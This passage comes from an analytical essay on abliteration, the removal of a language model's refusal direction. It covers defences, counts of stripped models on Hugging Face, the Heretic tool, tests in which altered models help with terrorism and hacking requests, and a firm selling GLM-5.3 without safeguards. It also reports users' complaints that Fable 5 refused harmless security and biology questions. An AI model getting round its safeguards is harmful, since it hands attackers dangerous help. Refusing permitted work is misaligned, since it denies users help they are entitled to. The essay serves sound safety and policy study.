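It is unclear how much of this to credit to the decision to publish, because a defence against abliteration partly undoes damage that the paper helped cause. Such a defence is a net gain only if someone else would have published the method anyway, which is likely. Two results could also help companies that never release their weights. In the forum discussion, Arditi suggested that companies could detect certain jailbreaks by checking for the refusal direction throughout a prompt, because it stays strong in the harmful part even when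 added gibberish stops the model from refusing. The decoy defence, with its repair, also cut the success rate of such gibberish from 27.7% to 0.4%, though attacks that persuasively reword the request still worked 36.3% of the time.

### Release decisions

The authors hoped to inform decisions about whether to release powerful models, but there is much less evidence that they did, and Nanda himself couldn't identify a change.

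There is still a technical case for caution. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". For instance, attempts to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge can fail after fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Meanwhile, open-weight models were within a year of the best closed ones, and the gap was shrinking. The two defences came out about a year later, but they don't overturn that assessment, because adaptive attackers still succeed against one and the other hasn't been tested against them.

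Bengio and colleagues see more promise in filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less of it. Filtering seems to work better for complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

Abliteration could help a developer decide whether to release a model. Someone will probably remove the model's refusals after release, so it makes sense to abliterate a copy beforehand and test how dangerous it is without them. Fine-tuning a copy would also work, but the 2024 method made the test cheap enough that its cost doesn't justify skipping it.

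## How abliterated models spread, and what harm is documented

Hugging Face hosts thousands of chat models whose refusals people have removed or weakened, and tests show that such models will help with very dangerous requests. There is much less evidence that any of these models has contributed to actual harm. It is unclear how many were made with methods that drew on the 2024 paper, since people can also remove or weaken refusals in other ways.

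### Counting altered models

Nanda has cited a figure of more than 2,000 abliterated models. Other published counts are higher, at least partly because they include models altered by fine-tuning or other means. Sokhansanj's September 2025 audit, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, covered 8,608 models with tens of millions of downloads in total. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues searched Hugging Face for altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Stokel-Walker gives a figure for July 2026, based on model tags.

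| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 8,608 | Models with safeguards removed by any method |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | Original altered models, by any method |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Those originals plus 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets |
| July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" |

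The two counts used different rules, so the fall from 8,608 to 6,500 doesn't mean that altered models became rarer. Compressed copies, which are the same models packed into smaller files that run on ordinary computers, make a particularly large difference to the totals. Each original in the 2026 study had 2.4 of them on average. One weakness of that study is that a language model sorted the 17,727 search results and nobody measured its accuracy.

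Downloads better indicate how much models are used, though one person can download a model many times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and counted more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Tens of millions of downloads would be roughly 1% of that total.

### How the supply grew

Garcia and colleagues found that the number of original altered models published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 over the next four and a half months. The increase coincided with the release of Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. Removing refusals had previously required some knowledge of how language models work. No Heretic models appeared in October 2025, but 132 did in November, more than half of that month's originals. The number of accounts publishing altered models rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, and Heretic's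 users were the least likely to stop after one model.

Altering models and packaging them for home computers are mostly done by different people. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, largely by converting other people's uploads. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain available elsewhere. Removing an original upload does even less to limit access once others have repackaged it.

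The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend an altered model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. The study attributes the faster growth to a popular program that had made altered models easy to install. Convenience therefore seems to have mattered more to application developers than the number of models available.

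### What the models will help with

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorist use of technology, published a pilot test of 27 models in July 2026. Outsiders had removed the safeguards from two of them. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism, covering 26 kinds of misuse. They made each request once and did not argue with refusals. They stated a harmful purpose in some requests, gave no purpose in others, and claimed to be a researcher in the rest.

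The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But the sample as a whole refused outright only 57% of the time, and in another 15% of answers the model gave a warning and then supplied the content. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, so a user willing to lie can get an ordinary model to do some of what an abliterated model will do for anyone.

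The testers judged the answers' usefulness against what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. About a third of the answers offered meaningful help beyond that. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. These results combine ordinary and altered models, so they can't show how much extra help came from removing refusals.

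Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September 2026, isolates that effect better because it tested the same model before and after abliteration. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

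Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on each of three standard tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The abliterated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, and Anthropic found no significant loss of ability. With abliteration or other simple techniques, attackers got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

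Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Such exploits mainly endanger people who haven't installed the latest updates. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to read its conclusions carefully, but anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the tests.

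Some altered models are less compliant. Sokhansanj found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model labeled "uncensored" may still not comply with every request.

### Evidence of actual harm

Very little public evidence connects an abliterated model to a particular victim. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI for operational help. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the tracker doesn't establish that any case involved an abliterated model.

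The better-documented cases involve closed models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude in cyber operations. Anthropic could detect and disrupt these operations because Claude runs on systems the company can monitor.

The GitHub applications come closest to evidence of criminal use. Garcia and colleagues classed 411 of the 1,643 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They considered the rest ambiguous. Publishing a hacking tool is some evidence of its developer's intentions, but nobody has shown that any of these tools led to a crime.

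The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because investigators may not learn of a model on a private computer unless they seize the machine, and prosecutions can come years after a crime. Still, if abliterated models had already transformed serious crime, some examples would probably have appeared on seized devices and in court papers. This argument is weaker for the newest models, such as GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only about three months by early December 2026.

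In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the effect on cybercrime to come from AI agents that criminals run privately and use across many stages of an attack. This forecast is plausible, and it depends as much on what the models can do as on whether they comply with harmful requests.

### A company selling models without refusals

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to Baptista and Chen, its protections included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening and monitoring, and abliteration undoes much of the refusal training.

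On 31 August, days after the planned release of the weights, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a service built on GLM-5.3 with many of its safeguards removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company markets the model for offensive security work, for testing AI agents and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A spokesperson said the company's models still refuse to write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

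The company says its method leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. Fafuła's results on investment decisions are a reason for customers to check this, especially if they use the model to test how other agents behave.

In October the company launched a cheaper version based on a DeepSeek model, days after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. It recommended the model to "defenders" and advertised that it doesn't retain what customers type or receive. Confidentiality matters to a security firm testing a client's systems, but keeping no records also greatly limits the operator's ability to look for misuse, which is the main safety advantage of a hosted service. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, mentions a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI agreed to write password-stealing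 code and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market of companies offering other developers' models with the safeguards removed. Some trade of this kind already existed. Garcia and colleagues describe an earlier AI service that commissioned an unrestricted model, which volunteers then repackaged 73 times.

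### Hugging Face's rule about purpose

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is debatable whether the policy covers a model that will do these things on request but whose maker claims no such purpose.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other altered models, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts also advertised models for cyberattacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

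A rule about stated purpose is fairly easy to apply, but uploaders can describe identical files differently. If the site mainly acts on descriptions, they can avoid removal by choosing milder words. Milder wording would also make altered models harder to count, since researchers find them largely through tags and keywords.

### The argument over free distribution

The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward objects to mass distribution and considers a well-known site full of ready-made models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, says open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones. An unrestricted copy is therefore more useful to an attacker than it was in 2024.

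The late Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, called safety alignment "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. This implies that the model isn't at fault if someone misuses an answer. That is a fair defence for the many requests where the answer is harmless or easy to find elsewhere. It is less convincing for models that can write and run attack code, because they can carry out part of an attack as well as answer questions.

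Security testers have the more practical complaint that a cautious model may refuse to write code they need. Their work is to find weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, without depending on a few closed-model companies.

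OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration could satisfy most professional testers without giving everyone the same tool, but it suits established firms better than a volunteer who maintains one piece of software in their spare time. The case for public unrestricted models therefore depends largely on how many small defenders would use them and couldn't get access another way, and there is little data on that.

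Some of the argument is about business and national rivalry. Wright contends that American fears of open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering banning domestic use of Chinese open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter defending open weights. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills.

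These positions closely match the companies' interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and has bought Hugging Face, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose business when customers can download a good alternative. These interests are a reason to want independent tests, but they don't make either side wrong. Huang also argues that open models are easier to make safe because more people can study them. That research may well improve the next model, but it won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

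### Proposed duties and the law

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and to disclose the results. It says a controlled release or no release may be appropriate if the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable. In July 2026 it knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, and the same reasoning applies to abliteration.

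Testing only whether a model's safeguards can be removed would rarely produce a surprise, since CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, already states that people who host a model themselves can circumvent them. Testing what the model can do without them is more useful, but Anthropic did this for GLM-5.3 only about a month after the weights came out, too late to affect the release.

Tech Against Terrorism also wants to place duties on the sites that host models and the companies that run them for customers. Companies that run stripped models at scale could check who their customers are. For hosting sites, the findings of Garcia and colleagues suggest focusing on the few accounts that repackage most of the models, because acting against them would affect far more copies than pursuing a thousand uploaders. This might not work for long, because much of the repackaging is automated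 and new accounts could take over. The same accounts also convert many ordinary models.

In the United States these remained proposals. The federal government introduced pre-release safety checks in August 2026, but they were voluntary and exempted open-source models. Wright reports that, as of early September, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. At a White House summit later that month, technology leaders signed a statement that AI companies should police themselves. President Trump reportedly called the statement "morally binding".

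### How much began with the 2024 paper

The paper's influence is easiest to see in the altered models. Heretic, a ready-made tool for producing them, derives from the method Arditi's team published. Muhamed and colleagues consider such tools, rather than fine-tuning, the usual way for people without much skill to remove a model's refusals.

A rough estimate from Garcia and colleagues' figures is that abliteration accounts for at least two-fifths of the 3,471 original altered models. Heretic accounted for 54% of original altered models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole four and a half months after its release, Heretic produced about 820 models, or 24% of the total. Another 17% were abliterated models with no identifiable tool. Abliteration's share is probably higher than these two groups combined, since a further 21% of the originals had no information about the method.

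Some of the growth would have happened without Heretic. On the same assumption, people using other tools published about 155 models per month after its release, up from 89 per month before. Some of them also used abliteration, but the increase suggests that demand was rising and that there were more good models to alter.

The paper has a weaker connection to the applications. The Dolphin family of models is the most common choice, used in 30% of them. It dates from 2023 and relies mainly on fine-tuning. One developer built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model. These tools are among the study's clearest examples of malicious intent, and they probably did not involve abliteration.

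By the time Heretic appeared, about 19 months after the forum post, other people's libraries and tutorials had made the method easier to use, and models had become much more capable. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals gives an attacker access to hacking skills that Z.ai trained into it and that the models of 2024 did not have.

The paper probably mattered more to Heretic's users than to a company selling an unrestricted GLM-5.3, because the company could have paid for fine-tuning. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each.
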